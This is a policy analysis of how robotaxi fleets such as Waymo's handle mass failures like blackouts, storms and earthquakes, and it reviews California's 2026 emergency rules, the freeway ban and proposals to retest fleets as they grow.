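Acting on a forecast gives the operator time to return cars to the depot while the streets are still clear. By the time a backlog forms, many cars already need help, and some routes to the depot may be blocked. However, a forecast storm may miss the city, while a backlog confirms that there is a problem. On 18 November, the operator combined the two approaches, reducing the fleet in response to the forecast and pausing service completely once streets had flooded. With a smaller fleet, fewer cars could get stuck, but those still in service were no better at handling deep water.

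CBS News reported that Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County by late 2025. If half were in the Bay Area, a one-day pause there would cancel about 16,000 rides, and probably more now that the fleet has grown. A pause may also make travel less safe. If the average ride were five miles and human drivers took all the passengers instead, Waymo's published crash rates would imply one extra injury crash for every four days of the pause. The number would probably be lower in a storm that keeps many people at home.

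Under a simple rule from weather forecasting, a pause that does harm C and would prevent harm L is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. If a stranded fleet would do five times as much harm as a day's pause, the operator should pause at a probability of 20%, even though most pauses at that level will turn out to be unnecessary. But if the operator bears only half of the harm from a stranded fleet, and ambulance patients and bus passengers bear the rest, it is in the operator's interest to wait until the probability reaches 40%.

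A withdrawal plan also relies on assumptions. During the blackout, Waymo's facilities also lost power, and the company told its cars to park so that it could bring them back to the depots in waves. An earthquake could close the depots and the roads leading to them, so the plan also needs parking places spread across the city.

### California's emergency rules

California's motor vehicle department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.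 The 30-second limit applies to calls to the company, not to requests for help from its cars, so an operator could meet it while hundreds of cars wait.

Reports differ on what companies must do within two minutes of an order to leave an area. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* says they must clear their vehicles in that time, while California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* says they must direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area. The second reading fits the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which says a manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet". A company can send that instruction within seconds even if its cars are stuck in a jam and cannot follow it.

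The department may restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or weather conditions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised. The definition of immobilisation refers to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. If only stops with such intervention count, the reports would have covered at most 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout.

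Evidence about mass failures fits most naturally in the safety case. The department asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case but does not prescribe a standard such as UL 4600 or require all the supporting evidence. A company could include a simulated blackout, but the department's explanation of the rule contains no requirement to do so.

### Permits and the freeway ban

The utilities commission had a chance to examine the question in 2026, when Waymo applied to serve more of California. San Diego's public transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December blackout. The commission's staff replied in a letter of 14 August that road safety was a matter for the motor vehicle department, and that they could only check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements.

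The staff had asked Waymo in May how it protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The staff found the answer "responsive" and approved the expansion. The letter does not mention any test of whether those procedures work when many cars fail at once.

The motor vehicle department has since taken tougher action over a different problem, announcing on 17 November that it had barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban remains until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, its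 second halt to California freeway service that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The order shows that the department can narrow a permit quickly, but it acted only after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The department also said that earlier corrective actions had not stopped these incidents. That is a reason to ask for test results when a company reports that it has fixed a problem, including the one behind the blackout.

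China reportedly froze new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage. FintecDaily reported that passengers in parts of Wuhan could hail cars again after a four-month halt, but this seems to conflict with 虎嗅网's later account of a service still at the testing stage. A freeze keeps fleets from growing while regulators investigate, but regulators don't learn from it how the existing cars would handle another outage. China's draft safety standard addresses lost communications only at the level of the individual car.

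No rule in either place appears to require operators to test many simultaneous failures. But San Francisco has asked the CPUC for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for exercises to test those plans.

### Koopman's demand and the operators' reply

Koopman told Fortune that if the blackout had been an earthquake, there would have been "thousands of robotaxis blocking the road". An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload mobile networks within minutes, just when ambulances most need the streets. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that a fleet can handle one.

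Convincing proof would have to cover all of these together. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo how it could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Their distance is an advantage in an earthquake because they would still have power. But they could help only if San Francisco's mobile network still worked, so a test that left the network intact would give too favourable a result.

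In its January filing opposing new CPUC rules over the blackout, Waymo cited its round-the-clock incident managers and more than 100 on-call specialists. It also opposed a proposal to require a new 30-day attestation when an expansion materially affects its passenger safety plan. The attestation was originally meant to ensure that a fleet gained experience on California's roads before carrying passengers, and Waymo says this reasoning does not apply to companies already operating there.

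This case is partly persuasive. Repeating the same paperwork for each small expansion would take time without revealing anything about a blackout. A detailed rule written after one power cut might also prepare companies for that power cut and little else. The industry does not oppose all regulation. The head of its trade association said that the April rules gave companies a "clear, workable path".

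The argument from experience is weaker. Years of service show that the cars can carry passengers on an ordinary day, but Waymo's confirmation rule was also backed by years of experience, and it failed when a larger outage affected a larger fleet.

### When growth should trigger a new test

An operator should repeat its tests before the fleet grows beyond the largest size at which it has passed them. The number of possible pairs of stopped cars rises with the square of the fleet size, so waiting until the fleet doubles would be too late. Growth of 20% creates about 44% more pairs, and doubling creates about four times as many. Retesting after every 20% of growth would therefore catch a problem with blocked streets while it was still fairly small.

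Waymo's national fleet grew from 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 to nearly 4,000 in August. At that pace, testing after every 20% increase in fleet size would mean a new test about every four months. Waymo would have to track the count in each city, because cars in the same city share streets, and the national total, because cars in all cities share assistants.

Other changes should trigger a test even if the fleet stays the same size, such as a cut in the number of assistants, a software update that changes when cars request help, or a new data feed that every car depends on. Waymo's expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto. Those steps can show whether a car copes with a new city, but early phases have too few cars to show whether a full fleet would.

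Most of these tests could be simulations, which are cheap to repeat, with a staffed drill after larger changes. California's motor vehicle department, which has the power to limit fleet size, could cap the company's fleet in each city at the largest number of cars with which it has passed a simulated blackout, and raise the cap whenever it passes with more.
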